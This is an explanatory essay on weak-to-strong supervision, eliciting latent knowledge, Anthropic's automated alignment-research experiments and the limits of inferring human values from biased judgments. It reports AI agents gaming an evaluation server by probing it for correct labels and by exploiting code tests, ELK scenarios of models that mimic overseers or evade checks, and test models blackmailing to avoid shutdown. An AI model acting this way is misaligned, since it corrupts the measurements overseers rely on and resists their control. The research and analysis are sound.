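Two experiments on language models also suggest that a student's gain does not depend only on its teacher's accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the 2023 language tasks and measured how similar each teacher was to its student before training. Li and Cai cite the study as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models complement each other. A teacher that is right on 70 of 100 questions and a student that is right on 60 may together know between 70 and 100 of the answers, depending on how much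 their correct answers overlap. In mathematics, *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that a teacher's ability to write out its reasoning mattered more than its size or accuracy. A teacher with 1.5 billion parameters could help a student with 7 billion in this way.

Comparing the teachers with one another isn't enough to find the best mixture, because their disagreements show how their errors differ but not the error they share, and the shared error can change which mixture is best. Correct labels make the choice manageable. With n correct labels whose average squared size is at most 1 for every input, Li and Cai bound the expected extra error from choosing an imperfect mixture of m teachers by (m − 1)/n. This bound doesn't depend on how many features the student has. For nine teachers and 400 correct labels, it is 0.02.

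Pooling the answers of human judges also helps less when they share the same errors. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human supervision, and proposes research on pooling several people's answers. If five people are each wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 30% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

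### Reporting the truth or predicting the supervisor

A student that learns to predict its supervisor copies every mistake, including kinds that never came up in training. Predicting the supervisor is the second of the two rules in Christiano and colleagues' example of the guarded diamond. They call a system that follows this rule a human simulator, and a system that puts its own knowledge into words a direct translator.

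They first looked for training data that would separate the two. For instance, one person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then supply the correct answers. But a system could fit this data by predicting what a very thorough person would conclude from the footage, and it would still miss any tampering that relied on physics no person understands. Giving people AI assistants means the system has to simulate people who understand more, but it doesn't rule out simulation.

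They therefore turned to regularisation, mostly assuming that the human labels contain no mistakes. Both rules then fit the labels equally well, so any penalty that is lower for the direct translator would be enough to select it. They reject a penalty if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples don't show that it would usually fail.

A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a direct translator only needs to know how each human concept appears in the system's own model of the world. A penalty on complexity, such as weight decay or early stopping, might favour the translator. But translation becomes more complicated as the system's model grows, while the human model stays the same size. If the system represents the room as atoms or fields, the translation needed to answer even "how many people are in the room?" may be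 more complex than the entire human model.

**Computation time.** Simulating a person requires working out everything that person would infer, even to answer one question, whereas a translator can look up what the system has already inferred. But if the training questions are easy enough for a simulated human, the simulator again needs only a fixed amount of computation, while a translator may have to consult a vast number of variables. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive than the previous one, because someone might find training questions that are hard to answer by simulation but easy to answer by translation.

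A penalty could discourage answers that depend on late steps of the system's computation. This could favour truthful answers when the system predicts the theft before it predicts the final video, because a truthful answer can then use the earlier steps. But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be stolen. The penalty would then favour a system that reports what people will believe over one that reports the truth.

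**Working with many models.** A translator is like a dictionary for one particular model of the world, so it would produce nonsense with another. A human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with many models, and training could penalise that. But the simulator can avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected model and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. This check is easy if the model is large but simple to describe, like a simulation in which every atom obeys the same few laws.

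Two nearly identical break-ins may differ only in whether the tampering is visible. A human simulator would report one and not the other, and someone comparing the answers might find the inconsistency suspicious. But a system could pass this check by predicting which sets of answers will look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues, who give this counterexample, call their argument far from watertight and think some check might make such pretence harder than telling the truth.

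The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, describe a further idea of penalising a system if its activations help another model predict what people will believe. One difficulty is that people are right about most ordinary questions, so a truthful system's activations would also help predict their beliefs, and it would be penalised too.

In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a method that works in every case exists.

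The problem is harder when the labels contain mistakes. Suppose the complexity penalty on a rule is the length in bits of its shortest description. If 1% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, a student that predicts the truth and treats the mistakes as noise has a loss about 0.08 bits per label higher than one that predicts the supervisor perfectly. Over 100,000 labels, that is about 8,100 bits. The description of the truth would have to be at least that much shorter than the description of the supervisor's rule for training to favour the truth, and the required difference grows with the number of labels.

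### Do larger students copy less?

In the 2023 experiment, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes even without early stopping, despite having more capacity to learn them. This suggests that size helps. The trend was the same for cross-entropy, so it didn't depend on how the team rounded probabilities to answers. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of other pretrained models when fine-tuning data is limited. Xu and colleagues' result for very wide students gives another reason why size may help.

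The opposing argument is that a student much stronger than its teacher will still copy it if given enough examples. The students trained by Busbridge and colleagues eventually did so, using up to 512 billion tokens of text. In a separate comparison with students of three sizes, the KL divergence between student and teacher was always lower for smaller teachers, so weaker teachers were easier to imitate. The students in these experiments learned from the teacher's full output probabilities over huge amounts of text, while Burns and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained students on far fewer labels.

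The two sets of results are compatible if larger models learn both the truth and the teacher's mistakes more easily. The description lengths used above allow a rough comparison of the two effects. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a student that treats the mistakes as noise loses about 0.47 bits per label. Copying the teacher therefore fits better once the number of labels exceeds the difference in description length divided by 0.47. The lengths below are invented for illustration.

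| Student | Bits to describe the truth | Bits to describe the teacher's labels | Labels after which copying fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 | 2,000 | about 3,200 |
| Large | 50 | 1,900 | about 3,900 |
| Large, and familiar with the teacher | 50 | 100 | about 110 |

The large student in the second row copies less than the small one because it learned much more about the task than about the teacher during pretraining. This resembles the 2023 experiment. With enough labels, it still copies the teacher, as in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments. The student in the third row is equally capable but has also learned how its teacher thinks, just as a model trained on human writing may have learned how people think. Copying becomes the better fit after only about 110 labels.

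## How well do these methods work on human preference data?

In their 2023 experiment, Burns and colleagues got their weakest results on pairs of chatbot replies, using the comparisons OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The student trained for one pass over the teacher's labels. It usually recovered about 10% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model, and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller than the student. For example, if the teacher picked the preferred reply 60% of the time and the ceiling model 70%, a typical student would reach about 61%.

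### Why was the 2023 result so low?

Burns and colleagues left this as an open question, but their own tests bear on three possible causes:

- **The student copies the teacher's errors.** Stopping at the best point would have recovered only a little more of the gap, so copying late in training explains a small part of the shortfall.
- **The student lacks a clear concept of a good reply.** This has the best support, because generative fine-tuning on the conversations and replies helped more than stopping at the best point did.
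- **The student is too far ahead of its teacher.** The evidence is against this. PGR did not fall as the gap in size grew, and training a chain of mid-sized models between teacher and student brought no improvement.

Random disagreement among the human labellers lowers all three accuracies in the PGR formula together, so it isn't a fourth cause. If the true accuracies of the teacher, student and ceiling are 60%, 75% and 90%, and 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracies become 56%, 65% and 74%, and the PGR is still 0.5. The gap between teacher and ceiling shrinks from 30 points to 18, which makes the PGR measurement less precise but doesn't bias it downward.

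However, shared labelling conventions could lower the PGR. Suppose the labellers followed a rule about when a chatbot should refuse a request, and the teacher was too small to learn it. The ceiling model would learn the rule from the correct labels, but the student couldn't infer it from the weak ones. The ICM method failed for this reason on poems that mention the sun. OpenAI's data are private, so outsiders can't check how much such rules affected its results.

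### Anthropic's automated search

The much higher figures from Anthropic's 2026 experiment come from public data and small open models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They chose this pair because the gap between the models was large, the teacher did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours.

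The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of chatbot replies with human ratings. Some of the test pairs came from the same collections. The rest came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks for reward models, and tested whether the student had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset.

The four earlier methods that two of the researchers tuned by hand were:

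- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on the labels in which the teacher was most confident;
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the student's own predictions;
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

The best of these methods reached a PGR of 0.23, while the nine Claude agents reached 0.97. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They shared their findings and code, and each started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Anthropic reports that without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

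Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | PGR | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | confident answers that stay the same when the two replies swap places |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | a mixture of the weak label and the base model's own opinion |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | weak labels that fit the student's representations |
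| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | the teacher's most confident labels, which the student learns first |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | examples on which the student's loss falls most during training |

All of these methods add a preference to the objective of matching the weak labels, so they are priors in the same sense as a penalty or a restriction. The first three rely most directly on what the student learned in pretraining.

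### Consistency when the replies swap places

A model that compares two replies should prefer the same one whichever comes first. Let p be the probability it gives to "A is better" when A comes first, and q the probability it gives to "B is better" when B comes first. The agents' best-documented method rewards the student for a high average of

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. A student that gives 90% to whichever reply comes first has p = q = 0.9 and scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A student that gives 90% to reply A in both orders has p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and scores 0.8.

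The method uses the weak labels before this stage. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) first finds a direction in the student's activations, and the teacher's majority verdict determines which end means "better". The student then trains once on the weak labels, with most weight on the examples where the teacher and the CCS direction agree. The method then makes small random changes to the student's LoRA weights and moves toward those that raise the score described above, using 200 unlabelled pairs at a time. The final prediction combines 16 such students.

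This prior removes only errors that depend on position. A student that always prefers the longer reply, with complete certainty, still gets the maximum score of 1. The only protection against such a rule is a better starting point for the student, which depends on the weak labels and the direction CCS finds. CCS can find the wrong direction, as it did when Canavan and colleagues added a professor's opinion to the prompt.

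Swap consistency had already mattered for preference data in the ICM experiments. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule that A can't be both better and worse than B, their search on Alpaca almost always ended with every example given the same label. On TruthfulQA, removing the consistency rule made results only moderately worse.

### Agreement with the student's own geometry

The overlap density method keeps half of the weak labels and discards the rest. It represents each pair of replies as a point, using the activations of the frozen student, and prefers examples with four properties:

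- a simple classifier trained on other examples can predict the weak label from the point's position;
- nearby points have the same weak label;
- the point lies in a crowded region;
- the teacher is moderately confident, since very high confidence may come from a shortcut and very low confidence from noise.

The student then trains as usual on the selected half.

This filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes when they are scattered among correct labels. It keeps them when the teacher mislabels a whole region, for example by preferring every reply with a bulleted list, because neighbouring labels then match. It may also discard correct labels for unusual replies, because their neighbours are few or different.

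EleutherAI tested similar filters, which dropped labels that disagreed with nearby examples, and they did worse than plain training. The two tests used different models, tasks and selection rules. The Claude agents could also check each version against correct labels before going further.

In the ICM experiments, Llama models did better when prompted with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels more closely matched the model's own understanding of the task. So how useful labels are to a student can depend on how well they fit its existing concepts as well as on how many are right.

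### Weighing the teacher against the base model

The EM posterior method uses the student before training as a second source of evidence about which reply is better. It queries this base model with several prompts and with the replies in both orders, then turns the answers into a probability. It combines that probability with the weak label by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the base model gives an 80% probability to A being better, and the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the probability of A is

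(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

so the new label favours A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%, and the new label favours B. The two opinions cancel when the teacher is right exactly 80% of the time.

The method has no correct labels, so it estimates the teacher's accuracy by comparing the weak labels with the base model's predictions. In the simplest version, a teacher with accuracy t should agree with the base model on a share 0.8t + 0.2(1 − t) of the pairs where the base model is 80% confident. That share is 62% if t is 0.7 and 74% if t is 0.9. The actual method also lets the teacher's accuracy vary with features such as the teacher's confidence and how stable the base model's answers are. It trains the student on the combined labels, re-estimates the teacher's accuracy with the student's new predictions, and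 repeats this once.

The method depends on the base model's probabilities being accurate. Suppose the base model assigns 80% probability to its choice on each of a set of pairs, but is right on only 65% of them. A teacher that is right 90% of the time would then agree with it on 62% of the pairs, and the method would estimate the teacher's accuracy at 70%. When the two disagree, the method would give the base model's choice a 63% probability of being correct, although the true figure is 17%.

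Using Bayes' rule this way also assumes that the teacher and the base model make their mistakes independently. If both prefer A, the calculation with a 70% teacher raises the probability that A is better from 80% to 90%. But if the teacher prefers A for the same bad reason as the base model, its agreement adds no information, and the calculation still makes the student more confident in the shared mistake.

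### Where the gains carried over

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested two methods that the agents had developed on chat data on a new task, judging solutions in mathematics and code. They allowed new training settings but did not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.47 on code, which was half its score on mathematics but, Anthropic reports, about double the human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics, but on code the student did worse than its teacher. This method relied heavily on predictions the student made before training, which were much worse on code than on mathematics.

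In the unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which used a chat helpfulness dataset, the best configuration raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the trial tested the EM posterior method, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describe it as a test of the agents' best method. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the highest-scoring methods would also have failed.

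According to the same researchers, the trial failed because the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels. In the Bayesian calculation, if the base model gives A a probability of only 52% and a teacher that is right 70% of the time picks B, the probability of A is 32%, compared with 30% without the base model. Preferences this weak are also little help in estimating the teacher's accuracy, since even a perfect teacher would agree with them only 52% of the time.

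The team suspects that it failed to draw out Sonnet 4's knowledge. It had the model answer with a single token, A or B, and did not try having the model reason first or comparing the probabilities the model assigned to whole replies. This explanation is plausible but untested. A model can also lack strong preferences because the replies in each pair are closely matched, or because the labels follow rules that pretraining didn't cover.

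### Searching with a server that knew the answers

The agents had no correct labels in their working environments, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set in effect a validation set. A method could look good partly because the agents had kept whatever happened to score well.

Luck alone can raise the PGR substantially. Suppose the ceiling is ten points above the teacher, and changing the random seed typically moves a student's accuracy by one point. The best of 100 equally good students will score about 2.5 points above their average, which adds 0.25 to the PGR. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

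Some agents extracted correct labels from the server. They changed their answer to one test example at a time and checked whether the PGR went up, doing this for the five examples they were least certain about. On code, agents ran the programs against tests instead of judging them, or worked out which model had written each solution and which models were usually right. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

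The tests on different data give limited protection against methods that exploit patterns in the training data. In mathematics and code, such methods also scored well on the separate test data because it contained the same patterns. The researchers used the chat data for the main search because they considered it harder to exploit. The best method's success in mathematics is evidence of a real gain, but the figure of 0.97 probably overestimates how well it would do on new preference pairs.

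### A stricter follow-up

Anthropic changed the evaluation in its next study of automated research, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents never saw the test examples. A separate Claude model read their code before each run, and one benchmark for each behaviour stayed hidden throughout. The leading method for each behaviour still beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

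In the follow-up, agents found training methods that survived a stricter test, but they did not repeat the weak-to-strong experiment. No weak teacher supplied the labels, and the rules forbade agents to train the models on their own answers. In a separate trial, Anthropic had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the chosen benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 designed the training and had benchmark scores to guide it, so the result provides little evidence about learning from mistaken labels.

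### From one preference dataset to another

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, an independent group, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), tested simpler priors on some of the same kind of data. They trained students on one collection of preferences and tested them on others, using three collections about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Llama 1B taught Llama 8B, and Qwen 1.7B taught Qwen 8B.

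The PGR of plain training, previously about 10% throughout, ranged from −89% to about 1,000% on data of the same kind, mostly because the gaps between teacher and ceiling model were tiny. In one case the ceiling model was only about a quarter of a point more accurate than the teacher, so a student that gained 0.45 points had a PGR of 173%. Differences in accuracy are more informative here than PGR.

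The group's own method, called anchoring, adds a penalty for moving the student's internal representations away from those of the pretrained model:

loss = misfit to the weak labels + λ × average squared change in the activations

The penalty applies to the last layer's activations on the text of the two replies. The next table compares this penalty with other restraints for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. It shows the student's lead over its teacher in percentage points.

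| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Mixing the trained weights with the pretrained ones | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| LoRA of rank 8 instead of 16 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on distance from the pretrained weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchoring | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

For students trained on HelpSteer3, every method helped on the two other datasets, but lowering the LoRA rank and mixing weights brought no gain on HelpSteer3. This may partly explain why LoRA and weight averaging seemed useless in 2023, when Burns and colleagues tested students on the same kind of data used to train them. Keeping a student close to the pretrained model can stop it from learning patterns specific to one dataset, even where it does little against the teacher's other errors.

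On familiar data, anchoring beat plain training in 11 of the 12 combinations of models and training data and tied in the other. The confidence loss beat plain training in only six. On unfamiliar data, anchoring did better than plain training in 18 of 24 comparisons and worse in five, though many differences were below one point. It failed most clearly with the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, which ended up 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues tried different penalty strengths and layers, but none fixed this. With Llama on HelpSteer3, the weakest of three penalties worked best, so the stronger penalties evidently removed useful signal as well.

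Weak labels caused little of the remaining shortfall on unfamiliar data. Even students trained on the first dataset's correct labels fell about 5.2 points short on average. Weak labels added another 1.15 points to the shortfall with plain training and 0.23 with anchoring.

### What a high PGR measures here

On chat pairs, a PGR of 1 means that the student agrees with the recorded preferences and benchmark labels as often as the same model does after training on correct labels. The model may be able to do better than this. On Alpaca, where a majority of four people decided the correct labels, ICM did better than training on one person's judgements, so training on human labels did not bring out the model's best performance. Agreement with recorded preferences also does not show whether those preferences express what people value.

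High accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful in training, where a student can find replies that the model overrates. Burns and colleagues did not test this use of the reward model. Le and colleagues tested a mild version, in which the reward model picked the best of four replies, and anchoring improved the choice.

Wen and colleagues went further and trained the assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 against their unsupervised reward model for 250,000 episodes. The reward model had learned from 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM. They evaluated the assistant with another reward model, the one Anthropic used in production for Claude Opus 4. If both reward models overrate the same kind of reply, the assistant's score will rise when it produces more replies of that kind.

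## Can any prior recover human values from flawed human judgments?

Student models have outperformed their teachers mostly when the student already represented the task, its priors made the teacher's errors hard to learn, and researchers had correct labels for tuning and testing. It is less clear that these conditions hold when the task is to decide how an assistant should treat a user who wants help with something legal but unwise.

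A model trained on human writing has learned a lot about what people value, so it may well represent the target concept. It has also learned what people say they value, what they approve of, and how these differ between groups. Labels on ordinary cases will often fit several of these concepts equally well.

Errors in human judgment are a bigger worry because cognitive biases and moral blind spots follow patterns, and a model trained on millions of human arguments has already been exposed to them.

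Correct labels are the hardest condition to meet. Burns and colleagues checked their student models against correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. To do the same for values, someone would first have to decide what makes a label correct. UK AISI's agenda on human supervision assumes that each output has a true quality that people could know in theory, even if they can't see it at the time. That assumption is reasonable for whether a bridge will stand, but two people who agree on every fact about a hospital may still disagree about which patients it should treat first.

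### One choice, several possible values

Suppose raters compare two replies to someone's poem, one flattering and one blunt, and 70% choose the flattering one. Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the formula

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

Burns and colleagues' reward models also used this formula, which treats raters as noisily rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose the better reply more often than not. On that assumption, the flattering reply is worth 0.85 more than the blunt one. But raters may also be biased toward praise, which would raise the log-odds of choosing the flattering reply without making it any better for them.

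| Explanation | Value of flattery over bluntness | Bias toward flattery | Predicted share choosing flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters want flattery | 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| Raters don't mind either way but praise sways them | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Raters want bluntness but praise sways them | −0.35 | 1.20 | 70% |

More ratings would measure the 70% more precisely, but they can't distinguish the raters' values from their biases. If the last row is right, a student that learns to flatter works against the people who trained it.

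A penalty will produce an answer, but one that depends more on the penalty than on the raters. A ridge penalty that treats value and bias alike splits the 0.85 equally between them, so flattery gets a value of 0.42. Making the penalty on bias three times as strong raises that value to 0.64.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the difficulty is not limited to flattery. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward function and output the behaviour directly.

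The theorem holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation. It also covers the labels that train a reward model, because rating replies is behaviour too. Without further assumptions, whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

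Learners usually escape results of this kind by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By that measure, these explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants only to behave in exactly this way, and always does what they want most.
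- The person wants to avoid behaving in this way, and always does what they want least.

Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the trivial explanations contain almost nothing else. Counting computing time as well as length doesn't rule them out. Banning them by name doesn't help much either, because one can build others from the same parts, for instance by using one trivial explanation on weekdays and another at weekends.

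A simplicity prior also fails to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If the sign of the reward function is reversed and the planner reverses it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols. For example, a patient who wants to recover but sometimes forgets the pills acts exactly like one who wants to stay ill but usually takes the pills by mistake.

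A sensible explanation needs far more detail, because it has to specify how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to take a position on what counts as rational, and people's judgments of this vary between cultures and individuals. Some people change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

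Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than trivial ones, but a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available. If people really do pursue goals with a flawed planner, then describing the goals and the flaws might be the most compact way to generate their behaviour, slightly shorter than the trivial explanations. Physicists have found useful laws even though one could invent equally trivial divisions between the laws of physics and the starting conditions of the universe.

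However, physicists can set up new starting conditions and check that the same laws still apply, while nobody can give a person an entirely new set of values and check that the same biases remain. The objection also doesn't resolve the problem of reversed signs. In physics, a needless double negation is harmless because it changes no prediction. But a developer who extracts a reward function from human behaviour will hand it to a more capable planner, which would work against the person's values if the sign were wrong.

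### Adding assumptions and other evidence

People regularly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not get from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A developer could build some of them into the learner.

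One option is to measure a bias where the goal is known and then correct for it elsewhere. Suppose raters check arithmetic, and flattering wording raises the log-odds of their choosing an answer by 1.2, whether or not the answer is right. Subtracting 1.2 from the 0.85 in the poem example gives −0.35, so without the bias the raters would prefer bluntness. The calculation assumes that praise affects judgments of poems as much as judgments of arithmetic. It also assumes that praise is only a distraction in both, although someone who shares a poem may want encouragement.

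Another option is to write down particular biases in advance. Owain Evans and colleagues did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), which infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from their movements in a simple grid world. One of the biases is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first few days of waiting and more slowly after that. In a common form, an amount of money t weeks away feels as if it were worth

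amount / (1 + kt)

With k = 0.2, $110 next week feels like $92, so the person takes $100 today. If both payments are a year further off, the $110 feels like about $9.50 and the $100 like about $8.80, so the person would rather wait for the $110. A model that counts the discounting as a bias will infer that the person wants the larger sum, but the same choices also fit someone who enjoys having money in hand.

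Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with those of people who saw the same actions and guessed the preferences behind them. Several explanations often fitted the same few actions, and in those cases the model reproduced the range that people gave. This is good evidence that the model had captured some of the assumptions people share, but not that those assumptions are right.

Evidence about how a person reasons might help reveal their values when their behaviour can't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and holds a hand that Bob can beat with only one combination of cards. Bob has been playing as though he has it, but Alice stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and trust his confidence. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. If we could follow her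 reasoning, we would see her either calculate from the cards that she will probably win or infer from Bob's manner that she will probably lose.

Reading a brain this way requires knowing which activity represents a belief and which represents a wish. In a comment on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless someone also had a function to turn the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. That function would have to contain the same normative assumptions.

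### What pretraining on human text can supply

Human writing contains many of these assumptions. For example, people explain that a friend bought something only because it was on sale, or that an uncle says he hates parties but is always the last to leave. To predict such passages well, a model has to learn much of how people distinguish what someone wants from what they say or do by mistake. A developer would still have to assume that these explanations are usually right, but this one short assumption would replace thousands of detailed ones.

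Several researchers have become more hopeful for related reasons. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever be made to understand human values. Leading systems then learned by trial and error in simulations, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games against itself. Language models instead learned from human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job partly because he expects current methods to be enough, says that pretraining now yields something that understands human values "fairly innately". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that models inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining.

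Safety tests from 2025 fit this picture. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes them in *Alignment is not solved*. One AI agent puts a model into a tempting scenario, such as a dark-web shopping service or a threat of imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another model judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did better than Sonnet 4.5 from September, which did much better than the models from May. Leike reports that a modest amount of new training data almost eliminated one group of failures, including blackmail to avoid shutdown. If so little training is enough, the models probably had the relevant concepts already.

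Leike adds that it would be just as easy to train a malicious version of Claude. So a model's understanding of good behaviour doesn't determine whether it behaves well, and it still has to be trained to do so. The tests also use misconduct that most people would recognise, such as blackmail, so they are a poor guide to how a model will handle questions on which thoughtful people differ.

Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, goes further in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He compares a model and a person by their extrapolated values, meaning roughly what each would want after learning more and thinking for longer. He finds the choice between Claude 3 Opus and a typical human close, but would probably choose Claude. This is an informed opinion, since nobody knows how to compute extrapolated values. He remains very worried about future systems, because people will no longer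 be able to check their behaviour directly.

Leike reports little progress on tasks without clear answers, although his team spent a good part of 2025 on the difficult ones. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the tasks it has labels for don't benefit from careful reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason can't improve results on them. If that is right, the failures reflect the available tests more than the methods.

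### Would every learner arrive at the same concepts?

Pretraining would be an even better source of values if all capable learners developed much the same concepts. Burns and colleagues cite John Wentworth's (2020) hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions" that are easier to draw out. On this view, people and models would both learn the concept of honesty because it is useful for understanding the world, and a few flawed labels could be enough to identify it.

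*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions for such agreement. Imagine two agents that make the same predictions but may use different internal variables. One agent can be sure that its variable translates into the other's terms if the variable meets two conditions, and without them there is no such guarantee:

- **Mediation.** Once an agent knows the variable, one part of the world carries no further information about the other parts.
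- **Redundancy.** An agent can work out the variable even if it doesn't see every part of the world.

Suppose someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. Only the coin's bias links the two sets of flips, and either set is enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points. Any agent that uses the morning's flips to predict the afternoon's will therefore need something equivalent to the bias.

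Some moral concepts may work like the coin. If people in many different settings condemn unprovoked cruelty for similar reasons, a model could learn the concept from almost any large sample of their writing. Fairness is harder to learn this way. Suppose half of the writers use "fair" to mean equal shares and half use it to mean shares in proportion to work. Nobody could work out one group's meaning from the other group's texts, so redundancy fails for the disputed part of the concept. A good learner would probably form two concepts of fairness and leave open which one a supervisor has in mind.

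More than one concept may meet both conditions. For example, what people approve of is at least as regular a feature of human writing as what is good for them. UK AISI's learning theory agenda raises a related problem. Human values concern things such as suffering and biodiversity, which a model has to infer from what it observes. Some methods learn hidden variables meant to match objects or causes in the world, but their training doesn't require these variables to match ethical concepts.

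### Whose values does the reference hold?

Regularisation preserves the answers a reference model has already learned to disputed questions. Suppose people split evenly over whether an assistant should bring up a user's drinking when the user asks only about poor sleep. A reward model trained on their choices gives both replies the same score. If the reference mentions the drinking 80% of the time, the student will too, however weak the KL penalty is. To bring the student to an even split, the reward for leaving the drinking out would have to be higher than the reward for mentioning it by about 1.4 times the penalty strength β.

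The confidence loss gives the student's own prediction even more influence. With a fixed threshold and α at 0.75, a student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 gets a target of 0.875 when raters are evenly divided.

Developers who select for accuracy will tend to keep a student that never gives the minority's answer. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, a student that always gives that answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while a student that gives each answer as often as people do agrees only 52% of the time.

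In Canavan and colleagues' study, bootstrapped prompting favoured politically liberal answers, which is some evidence that pretrained models lean that way. Regularisation toward such a model would favour liberal answers before any supervisor had given a judgment. The study's result comes from one method on one dataset, so it is weak evidence about the model's leanings on other questions.

A reference can also preserve errors that almost everyone shares. A language model trained only on 18th-century texts would have assigned high probability to many defences of slavery. Penalising a student for diverging from that model would have made it harder for the student to learn from the few supervisors who objected to slavery, but would also have protected it from supervisors whose values were worse than was typical at the time.

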